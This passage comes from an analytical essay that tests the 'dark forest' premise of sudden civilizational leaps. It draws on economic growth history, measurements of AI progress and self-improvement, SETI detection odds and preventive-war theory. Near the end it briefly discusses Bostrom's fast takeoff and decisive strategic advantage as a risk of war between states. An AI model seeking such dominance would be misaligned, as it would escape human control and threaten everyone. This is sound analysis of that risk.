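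Roodman notes that his equation leaves out three things: real economies improve in steps, people change how much they invest as circumstances change, and the Earth has limited resources. When he adds a stock of natural resources that production depletes, simulated output rises sharply and then falls to zero. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that human growth is unstable and could end in either a boom or a collapse. His evidence supports this more modest conclusion better than it supports a forecast for 2047.

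### Two centuries of steady growth

The richest economies show no such acceleration. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. At that rate, it doubles every 41 years and rises a thousandfold in about 400 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during this period, but none changed the long-run rate much.

Growth in total output has probably slowed. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person had grown at its average rate throughout, growth in total output would have fallen from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

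Roodman points out that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. A larger economy can support more people, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Growth should therefore speed up unless something offsets this feedback. Two changes apparently offset it in the twentieth century. Richer people had fewer children, which broke the link from output to population, and ideas became harder to find even as societies hired more researchers. Nobody has a good explanation for why these forces balanced so closely for so long.

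The steady period might therefore be a pause in a much longer acceleration, or the start of a permanent slowdown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which trend deserves more weight, but notes that limits set by human biology might not hold if machines can replace human labour. AI that can do research would restore the link between economic growth and the capacity for research, because an economy can build computers much faster than it can raise scientists. The earlier acceleration is therefore relevant again, but only if AI can replace researchers.

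### What one civilization's history can support

All these curves describe the same history, and the data for most of it are largely guesswork. Roodman sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier, so his oldest figures for output are population estimates multiplied by a constant. He uses an error range of plus or minus 100% for population in 10,000 BCE and 75% for the year 1. A contributor to the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who built such a model admits that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may be no better than verbal argument.

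Even with better data, human history would still be a sample of one. Roodman considered treating the Americas before European contact as a second case, which would have been a real test, but the estimates were too few and too uncertain. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that the first great acceleration was not due to chance. Modern industry began in one region and spread to the others, so it is much harder to tell whether they would have developed it on their own.

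Roodman's estimate of the chance of takeoff also depends heavily on when the data start. When fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onward, his model makes it almost certain that humanity would eventually take off. When he adds three much older estimates, reaching back to 1 million BCE, the model gives the early humans of that date a 2% chance of ever taking off. He suspects that the model is too simple to cover both periods, because language changed how ideas spread. But he also points out that only the descendants of a species that took off could write such a paper. The same selection effect weakens Luo Ji's analogy with Earth.

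The simulations do partly support Luo Ji on timing. In one set of 20 histories, all starting from the conditions of 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Two civilizations that started level and followed the same rules could therefore explode eight thousand years apart, and even an observer who knew those rules perfectly couldn't predict which would go first.

### How fast AI is improving

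AI researchers have much better data, but it covers only a few years. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20%, and the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

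METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warns that longer measurements are unreliable with its current tasks. The most recent part of the curve is therefore the least certain. The horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can manage, and doubling that length doesn't necessarily double the science the model produces.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Since the speed-up, the index has followed roughly a straight line. This seems to fit Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which predicts that AI progress will look "more linear than exponential" because friction in the research process weakens each round of improvement.

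However, whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a relationship between the index and training compute that implies about 15 extra points for every tenfold rise in effective compute. A steady gain of 15 points a year is therefore linear on the index but corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, which rises tenfold each year.

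Much of that growth comes from spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so have staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments. A company that has to triple its research inputs every year to keep up its pace is relying on added resources rather than on a machine that improves itself.

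### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The direct evidence comes mostly from the companies that build AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, does. The share of the work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Yet in a September 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

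Those two findings are consistent. Even if the work Claude now leads took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if human time sets the pace. AI would have to take on half of the work by this measure to double the pace, unless it also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Other signs point the same way but are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that OpenAI raised the share of its research computing used for internal coding 100-fold in six months. Both figures show that companies use AI heavily, but lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and computing is an input to research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technologist and novelist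 Ramez Naam looks instead at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and interprets them as flat.

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1,

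with each factor measured in proportional terms. The return to research plays the same role as Eth and Davidson's r, and the other two factors allow for software twice as efficient giving a company less than twice as much research.

This estimate uses a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Gaining one point on Epoch's index requires about 15% more software efficiency, and at a return of 1, that requires about 15% more research. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

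They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point, which is less than the loop needs. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

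This result could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only human labour. If labour makes up a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, a fourfold gain raises total research effort by about 60%, or only 3% per point.

A higher return to research would reverse this conclusion. At 1.8, which is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 9%, equal to the higher estimate of the gain. The gain may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If engineers' entire fourfold improvement had come during the last nine points, the loop would already have reached the 15% threshold.

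In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements carry over from one generation of AI to the next. It finds that they can start to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up, and that rapid progress can occur without any such amplification. The observed pace of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

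Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is most likely to speed up work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, and may do little for messier fields. AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. In a survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years.

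### Software and electricity

Physical growth is much slower than growth in software, even inside the AI industry. The International Energy Agency puts data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two growth rates can differ so much because data centres are used for a great deal besides AI, and because newer chips do more calculation per joule.

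Growth of 17% a year is very fast for a use of energy, and would double it in about four and a half years. But the 485 terawatt-hours a year that data centres use is an average of about 55 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of all the power humanity uses. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was about 8 gigawatts, while growth of 2% a year in humanity's total energy use adds about 400. If data centres could keep up their present pace, their power use would grow a thousandfold in about 45 years, to nearly three times what humanity uses today.

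They may not be able to keep it up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Local opposition might not stop a civilization that believed its survival was at stake, but power stations and transmission lines would still take years to build.

Models predict an explosion in the whole economy only on the assumption that automation spreads beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation uses trends in AI progress, but it assumes the degree of automation, and also that the automation of further tasks outpaces any bottlenecks.

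### Which rates anyone has observed

The table sorts the main growth rates by the evidence behind them.

| What grows | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American output per person since 1820 | 41 years | Observed |
| Humanity's energy use | About 35 years | Observed |
| World output, 2000–2019 | 19 years | Observed |
| Data-centre electricity, 2024–2025 | About 4.5 years | Observed, for one year |
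| Efficiency of AI software | About 8 months | Estimated from past models, while research inputs also grew |
| METR's time horizon | About 3 to 7 months | Observed, for tasks of up to about 16 hours |
| World output in Roodman's model | Shrinks towards zero by about 2047 | Extrapolated from one history |
| World output in Hanson's next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Extrapolated from three earlier speed-ups |
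| An industry run by robots | A few years, falling to days | Assumed from manufacturing rates and the growth of living things |

The shortest observed doubling times all belong to AI systems, and no large physical quantity has been observed to double in a year or less. An observer at Alpha Centauri who knew everything in the table would have good reason to monitor Earth's computers. But industrial growth, which the observer would most need to fear, is still at its usual rate.

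## Whether a neighbour would be found before its leap

A neighbour's leap can surprise a civilization only if that civilization had already found the neighbour and left it alone. If it finds the neighbour only after the leap, it finds a civilization that is already strong.

### The chance of looking at the right moment

Suppose distant astronomers can recognize a living planet by the gases in its atmosphere for two billion years, and that a leap lasts 300 years. The chance that one look at a random moment catches the leap is 300 divided by two billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Counting all 10,000 years since farming began as part of the leap raises the chance only to 5 in a million. Nearly every look during the two billion years would show a planet with life but no technology.

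A civilization that keeps watching has a better chance, since looking once a century would catch a 300-year leap about three times. But its neighbours change as stars move. Zuckerman (2019) points out in *Why SETI Will Fail* that the Sun moves at about 10 kilometres a second relative to nearby stars, so it takes about three million years to travel 100 light-years. If a watcher can study each living planet for three million years out of two billion, it has about a 0.15% chance of observing that planet's leap, even if every living planet eventually has one.

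Liu's characters assume that a civilization stays hidden unless it reveals itself. Smith objects that space is mostly transparent, so advanced civilizations could build big telescopes. He estimates that seeing details one centimetre across from 10 light-years away would take an array as wide as Saturn's orbit, which he considers out of reach. But by the same optics, an array only about 50,000 kilometres wide could see details a kilometre across. Smith argues that the most advanced civilizations should therefore check every star and destroy whoever they find, and that humanity's survival suggests nobody is doing so.

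This is a strong objection to the idea that keeping quiet is enough to stay safe, since a finder with good telescopes probably knows about a planet long before anyone there builds a radio. It is a weaker objection to the premise about leaps, because even a perfect telescope can't remove the signal delay.

If neighbours notice only radio, they learn of a civilization much later. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) estimates how old a civilization must be before its signals have spread far enough to make a reply or a visiting probe likely. It finds that two-way contact requires civilizations to last more than about 3,000 years. A 300-year leap that began with radio would end long before that.

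The finder also has to recognize that its neighbour is weak. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern resort and concludes that his galleon can beat anything the locals have. Old-fashioned radio signals could mislead an alien in the same way, and an advanced civilization might fake them to lure attackers into revealing themselves.

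### How much older the finder would be

If two civilizations arise at random times within the same billion years, the chance that they arise within Δ years of each other is about 2Δ divided by a billion, provided Δ is small.

| Largest gap between them | Chance |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 6 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 2 in 1,000 |
| 100 million years | 19% |

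The average gap is about 333 million years, but with enough civilizations, some pairs will be much closer in time. A thousand civilizations make about 500,000 pairs, and in about ten of these, the two civilizations would have arisen within 10,000 years of each other. But two random places in the Milky Way's disc are typically more than 40,000 light-years apart, so in most of those ten pairs, both civilizations would finish their leaps before either could see the other's begin.

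The median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is also about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, according to calculations cited in *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009). Some event could have made civilizations arise closer together in time, for example a burst of gamma rays that set back life across much of the galaxy. But even if every civilization arose within the same ten million years, any two of them would have only about a 0.2% chance of arising within 10,000 years of each other.

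Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, reach a similar conclusion from how long civilizations last. They assume that a civilization faces the same risk of ending every year, and that others are equally likely to detect it at any point in its life. Long-lived civilizations are then easier to find because they are around for longer. The chance that a detected civilization is younger than a years is

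1 − e^(−a/τ),

where τ is the average lifetime. If τ is a million years, only about 3 in 10,000 detected civilizations would be less than 300 years old. Nobody knows τ, but Kipping and colleagues find that humanity's first contact would probably be with an older civilization as long as τ could plausibly be more than about 2.7 times humanity's own age.

The detection assumption doesn't hold for a civilization that watches continuously, because it would find each newcomer as soon as the newcomer became visible. The watcher would still be far older than the newcomer in nearly every case.

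### If technology has a ceiling

How much danger a newcomer poses to an old civilization depends on whether technology has a limit. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) suggests that old civilizations may be dormant, waiting for a colder universe in which computing takes less energy. It assumes that they have reached the limits set by the laws of nature, and that a little over a million years is enough to do so. If so, a civilization with a 300-million-year head start would have been at those limits for nearly all that time, and a newcomer could at most catch up.

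Physics offers some reasons to expect a ceiling. Nothing travels faster than light. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and hydrogen fusion already releases about 0.7% of that. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

These limits are only as reliable as present physics. Someone in 1850 who thought coal was close to the best possible fuel would have been wrong by a factor of about 20 million, because hydrogen fusion releases that much more energy per kilogram. The limits also apply to quantities such as speed and energy, and there is no known limit on how cleverly a civilization can use them. Korhonen assumes a ceiling too, but calls the assumption "debatable".

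If technology has a ceiling, a newcomer that reaches it is dangerous only if attack beats defence at that level, as it may well do against a civilization that lives on one planet. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object at half light speed carries the energy of about 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, half his figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. With a telescope like Hubble, the target might see a starship approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before it hit. Mature civilizations would have better telescopes, but also better ways to avoid being seen by them.

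A civilization spread over thousands of star systems is much harder to destroy, and a newcomer with equally good technology would still have only one star's energy and materials to fight with. At the technological ceiling, newcomers are therefore mainly a danger to old civilizations that stayed in their home systems, perhaps because they chose the slow, sustainable growth that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe.

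If capability has no ceiling, the older civilization's head start persists as long as it keeps growing at the newcomer's rate. If it grows more slowly, the gap narrows, but that can take a very long time. For example, if capability is proportional to age, a civilization 300 million years older than a newcomer is about 300,000 times as capable when the newcomer is 1,000 years old, and still twice as capable when the newcomer is 300 million years old.

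A newcomer can overtake only if the older civilization has stalled. Liu's Trisolarans are an example, because their climate keeps destroying what they build. The near-light-speed travellers in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* are another, because they have only about 1,000 years on board to invent anything while ten million years pass in the galaxy. Hiding could also cause a stall, so a civilization that follows Luo Ji's advice to hide may become easier to overtake. Smith suggests that frightened civilizations might avoid large structures and powerful spacecraft, but he then wonders who would be left to do the exterminating.

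### Probes near every living planet

An old civilization might be able to watch from nearby. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that advanced civilizations could station robotic probes near planets where intelligence might develop. At a tenth of light speed, a wave of self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in about a million years, plus the time spent copying themselves. A civilization 300 million years ahead would have had ample time.

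A probe that only observes doesn't help much with the signal delay. Its report takes d years to reach home and an order takes d years to come back, so the response time is 2d years, the same as for a light-speed strike launched from home. To remove the delay, a probe has to be armed and able to act without orders. The older civilization would then depend on a weapon it might not have been able to inspect for millions of years. If the weapon worked, its owner could leave weak neighbours alone until one became a threat. A civilization that fears leaps therefore has a reason to build sentinels, at least if it is old enough to have them in place in time.

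One reply is that there is no sign of any probes, but according to Benford's *Looking for Lurkers* (2019), hardly anyone has looked. Benford recommends searching the small asteroids that share Earth's orbit, which nobody had examined with planetary radar at the time. A probe could hide well on one of these for a while, but they keep such orbits for only about 330,000 years on average. A probe that had watched for two billion years would have had to move some 6,000 times, or wait somewhere more stable, such as the asteroid belt.

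It is also possible that nobody would bother to look. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) argues that Earth must be a prime target for study, but it assumes that life is rare. If living planets are common, a curious civilization would have much less reason to send a probe to this one, though a civilization that feared leaps would still have a reason to watch them all.

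### Earth's two billion years of visible life

A civilization that feared leaps and could not station armed probes might do better to strike at the first signs of life, long before a civilization capable of a leap could develop. Korhonen calls waiting for a technological civilization to appear "a deeply flawed strategy" for a hostile power that is a billion years old. He adds that if such powers look for living planets, it is hard to explain why humanity still exists.

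Zuckerman estimates that millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light-years of Earth since oxygen built up in its atmosphere about two billion years ago. He argues that any civilization around one of those stars would have detected Earth's life and come to investigate. Since there is no evidence that any did, he concludes that such civilizations must be very rare. The argument is even stronger for the rarity of hunters who destroy living planets, because they would not need to be curious or willing to travel.

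However, Earth's life may have been hard to detect for most of that time. *Finding Signs of Life on Earth-like Planets* (2020) finds that oxygen at a tenth of today's level would reveal life to a distant telescope, and dates that level to between one and two billion years ago. Reinhard, Olson and colleagues (2017), in *False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets*, put oxygen at only 0.05% to 1% of today's level for most of that period. They conclude that oxygen and ozone have been good signs of life on Earth for only about the last 500 million years. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) says ozone might have been detectable earlier. The disagreement is mostly about the makeup of Earth's ancient air, so assuming that aliens have better telescopes would only partly resolve it.

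A hunter would also risk false alarms. *From Anoxic to Oxic Earth* (2026) finds that no single gas reveals what stage a planet has reached, and warns that a lifeless planet can have oxygen in its atmosphere. Even where the hunter detected life correctly, most of the planets would never produce a civilization. If one in a million did, the hunter would have to destroy a million living planets to prevent one possible rival, and every strike could reveal the hunter to someone else. This might persuade it to wait for signs of technology, but a neighbour could then make its leap before the hunter responded.

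Humanity's survival may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because survivors will find their own planet untouched however many others hunters destroy. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why humans are here, and suggests that they are the first to reach this stage.

Even with this selection effect, Earth's history is some evidence against frequent strikes. Suppose hunters strike each visible living planet at random, once every 100 million years on average. The chance that a planet survives is about 0.7% over 500 million years and 2 in a billion over two billion years. Almost all observers would therefore live on planets where intelligence appeared soon after life became visible, unless such planets were millions of times rarer than those where it appeared late. Strikes are probably much less frequent than this if Earth's life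 has been visible for two billion years, but the evidence is weaker if it has been visible for only 500 million.

Other planets would provide a better test, since humans could exist either because hunters spared them or because there were no hunters. If astronomers find many nearby planets where life has been visible for a billion years or more, it will be hard to believe that anyone in the region attacks at the first signs of life.

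### How often an expanding civilization would meet a weak one

Hanson has also modelled civilizations that expand across the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another like it.

The model assumes that evolution must pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilization. With six such steps, the chance of success by a given time grows with the sixth power of that time, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilizations should then arise far in the future, on planets whose stars outlast the Sun, which makes humanity surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which no newcomer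 can arise in empty space.

They also infer that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see the huge regions they control. A civilization expanding at high speed arrives soon after its light does, so it already controls most of the places from which anyone could see it.

The model implies that weak neighbours are very rare unless almost none of them become grabby. Let R be the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one. In the middle case, R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, R must exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active there now.

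The model can be roughly extended to cover leaps. If R is 1,000, there is about one active quiet civilization for every 10,000 galaxies like ours. The largest grabby civilizations in the model end up with the equivalent of about 30,000 such galaxies, so one of them might come across about three quiet civilizations during its whole expansion. The chance that any of the three was in the middle of a 300-year leap when found would be about 1 in 1,000.

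These numbers depend on grabby civilizations being visible. Moore (2022) reviewed the model favourably for Centauri Dreams but questions some of its assumptions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without obvious signs, which would make an empty-looking sky much weaker evidence that no one is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes these civilizations make might be too subtle for us to have noticed, and that the expansion could then be slower.

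A defender of Luo Ji could also say that the dark forest explains why R might be enormous. If hunters destroy every civilization that expands visibly, almost none become grabby, and the galaxy could contain many quiet ones. But hunters that effective would remove the deadline, leaving humanity's early arrival unexplained.

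## Whether an expected leap is a reason to strike first, among civilizations and among AI rivals

If a strong civilization does find a weak neighbour before the neighbour's leap, it must decide whether to attack now because the neighbour will be stronger later. Many states have faced the same decision about a rival. Political scientists call such an attack a preventive strike or, on a larger scale, a preventive war.

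### Why a rising power can't buy peace

War between rational sides is puzzling because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would like to placate its stronger rival by promising to stay generous after it has grown, but nobody can enforce that promise. Once the state is strong, it will do better by demanding more, and its rival knows this in advance.

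Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this leads to war. Let d be the share of the disputed value that war destroys, and Δ the coming rise in the rising state's chance of winning. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it does better to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields one unit of income a year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of that income. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

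- If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year.
- If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole income for this year. From next year, the rising state could expect 0.56 a year from fighting, so it will accept no less. The declining state is left with 0.44.

By waiting, the declining state gains 0.44 this year but loses 0.12 in every later year, so after about four years it is worse off for having waited. The formula gives the same result, since 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50%, the declining state could keep 0.6 a year in peace and would have no reason to fight.

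The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Spread over ten years, the same rise would be only four percentage points a year, and the rising state could make a new concession each year to offset it. Powell's general condition depends on how large the shift in each bargaining period is relative to what the two sides save by not fighting. Between civilizations 50 light-years apart, one offer and its answer take a century, during which a neighbour growing at 2% a year becomes seven times as capable. Signal delay can therefore turn ordinary growth into a large, sudden shift that makes bargains fail.

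The states in Fearon's model know exactly what their rivals want and still end up at war. Ending the chain of suspicion would therefore not be enough to make a weak civilization safe. Even if it could prove beyond doubt that it is peaceful today, it couldn't guarantee that its descendants will be peaceful a thousand years from now.

Fearon's declining state has less to fear than Luo Ji does, though. It attacks now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later. It doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because war would still harm the rival. Luo Ji fears extinction, so he also has to assume that a neighbour that becomes strong could destroy him and lose little by doing so. If every attacker loses that little, as in Naudé's model, d is close to zero, and even a tiny expected rise satisfies Powell's condition. The conclusion then depends more on attackers losing little than on large leaps.

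This reasoning has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too fast. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

### How large the threat must be

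*Dark Forest Theory* works out how likely an attack must be before striking first is safer than waiting. Suppose that two civilizations have found each other, that a strike by either succeeds with probability q, and that the other side strikes with probability r. A civilization that waits dies if the other strikes and succeeds, which has probability rq. A civilization that attacks dies if its own strike fails and the target's return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. If strikes cost almost nothing, attacking is therefore safer when

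r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.3.

The essay replaces r with the total threat, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ), where p is the chance that the neighbour is hostile now and γ is the chance that a harmless neighbour becomes lethal. If both are 1%, the threat is about 0.02, far below the threshold. If γ rises to 50%, the threat is 0.505, well above it. The threat crosses the threshold when γ is about 29%. On these numbers, Luo Ji would need to show that a leap has nearly a one in three chance of happening before anyone can check, but he shows at most that a leap is possible.

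Peace is still fragile below the threshold. If each side expects the other to hold back, both are right to do so. But if each thinks the other is as likely to strike as not, r is above 0.3 and both should attack. According to the essay, if the threat is 0.02 and strikes succeed more than 49% of the time, striking is the safer choice for a civilization with no idea what the other will do. So two civilizations that have found each other might fight even if neither could leap. A high chance of a leap removes even the possibility of stable peace.

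All of this assumes, as the essay acknowledges, that a civilization able to destroy another will try to. If a neighbour that becomes able to do so tries only with probability w, the future threat is γw. If γ is 50% and w is 10%, the total threat falls from 0.505 to about 0.06, and waiting is safe again.

A strike can also create the hostility it is supposed to prevent. Suppose a neighbour has a 50% chance of becoming able to destroy you, and a probability w of trying if it can. If you leave it alone, the chance that it tries is 0.5w. If you strike and 30% of strikes fail, there is a 15% chance that it survives and later becomes able to destroy you, with a strong reason to do so. If it would then attack, striking reduces the risk only when w is above 30%. This assumes that the survivor can tell where the strike came from and that the damage doesn't slow its growth. An attacker that could hide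 its position or cripple any survivor would have a stronger case for striking.

### Two simulations that disagree

In the simulation where leaps doubled the share of discovered neighbours that non-hostile civilizations struck, from 18% to 36%, most victims were weak. Civilizations struck 68% of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller, 1% of their peers, and none that were larger. A small neighbour could hardly hit back, and the attacker lost almost nothing by striking it. A median of only 13% of newcomers survived their first 100 time steps.

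This happened even without hostile civilizations, when the median share of discoveries that led to a strike was 37%. Visibility had a larger effect, with the share falling to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of revealing the attacker to everyone else.

The essay's other simulation produced nearly the opposite result. Its civilizations inherit a tendency to strike or hold back, rather than reasoning about threats, and those that survive leave descendants. With 10% of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, the tendency to strike nearly died out among the non-hostile civilizations. Most targets had never noticed their attackers, so destroying them removed few threats, while failed or visible strikes brought retaliation. Striking remained common only when 30% of civilizations were hostile, 95% of strikes succeeded, and no other civilization could see the strikes.

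The second simulation leaves out growth, so a weak neighbour never becomes a strong one. This makes it a poor test of Luo Ji's whole argument but a useful check on one part. Fear of civilizations that are already hostile is seldom enough to make striking everyone worthwhile, so the case for killing a neighbour that hasn't noticed you depends mostly on how dangerous it may become.

### A target that leaps before the strike lands

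The more likely a leap is, the less reliable a strike becomes, because the target may leap while the weapon is on its way. Suppose a neighbour d light-years away has a chance h of leaping in any given year, and that a leap immediately makes it too strong to destroy. A light-speed strike lands 2d years after the moment the attacker sees, so the chance that the neighbour leaps in time is

1 − e^(−2dh).

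At 1,000 light-years, with h equal to 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 18%. A weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would land 11,000 years after the moment the attacker sees, which raises the chance to about 67%. A civilization that fired light-speed weapons at a hundred such neighbours would expect about 18 of them to be powerful by the time the weapons arrived.

The attacker could instead send a question, wait for the answer, and fire only if it looked worrying. That would delay the strike by 2d years, so striking at once helps only if the neighbour would have leapt during the 2d years after an immediate strike would have landed. The table gives both chances for a neighbour 1,000 light-years away.

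| Yearly chance of a leap | Leap comes before an immediate strike lands | Leap comes in the following 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 15% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost zero |

The last column shows the most an attacker can gain by striking without waiting for an answer. This gain never exceeds 25%, whatever the distance or leap rate, because a strike has little to prevent if leaps are rare and usually arrives after the leap if they are common.

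A defender of Luo Ji could answer that the choice is between striking now and never striking. If a neighbour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaping each year, it will almost certainly leap within 100,000 years, so a strike with an 82% chance of arriving before the leap may look attractive. This reply is fair if the attacker expects nearly every neighbour that leaps to become hostile. It also depends on leaps giving no warning. If a leap took longer than the response time and its beginning were visible, the attacker could wait until it began before striking.

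### Parties nobody has seen

So far, we have considered only an attacker and its target. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. If so, something may be stopping them from attacking one another, and two civilizations that realize this can each expect the other to hold back. Restraint is stable when both sides expect it, so a change in expectations alone might keep the peace.

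How much danger a newly found civilization faces depends on why others have survived. If civilizations refrain from striking because others might see them do it, the new neighbour is fairly safe. But they may have survived by being very good at hiding, in which case we can infer little from their survival about what happens to those that are found.

Dam shows that an even chance of an unseen party acting is enough to undermine a case for striking that ignores such parties, even when the target is a known aggressor. In his example, a civilization's neighbour will attack it at every opportunity. If nobody else acts, striking gives the civilization 2.63 expected time steps out of three, and doing nothing gives it 1.91. Striking is certain to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most about 45%. With 200 later steps instead of two, that limit drops to about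 4%, because unseen parties have more time to punish the attacker or to help a civilization that held back.

The size of that drop depends on allowing for very capable helpers. The limit also depends on distance. With six later steps, it is about 40% if an unseen party could reply at once, but 77% if none is close enough to reply before the fifth step.

Being seen may not even hurt the attacker. Dam describes a case in which a strike reveals the attacker to a weak hunter, whose own attack then leads a strong hunter to look for prey elsewhere. Several hunters might also want a newcomer dead but each prefer that another take the risk, which Navarro and Pereau analyse as a volunteer's dilemma. These cases don't prove that restraint is safer. A civilization with good evidence about who else is nearby could still reasonably strike, but Liu's hunters have no such evidence.

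### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry about AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. A project that went through a fast takeoff well ahead of its rivals might gain one. Companies cannot lawfully strike a competitor that seems close to such an advantage, but states have armies and intelligence services they could use.

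In the dark forest, the strong civilization fears that a weak one will leap past it, whereas in the AI race the laggard usually fears the leader. A country that is behind in AI but equal in nuclear weapons may see its position as good today but hopeless in a few years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and commitment problems, to this situation. It concludes that both create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, and commitment problems matter more.

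Under Powell's condition, even if a state's chance of losing a war were to rise from zero to 100%, it would gain from fighting now only if war destroyed less than half of what was at stake. Nuclear war would probably destroy more. The declining state can wait because its rival would also want to avoid such a war later, so it can keep much of what is at stake without fighting.

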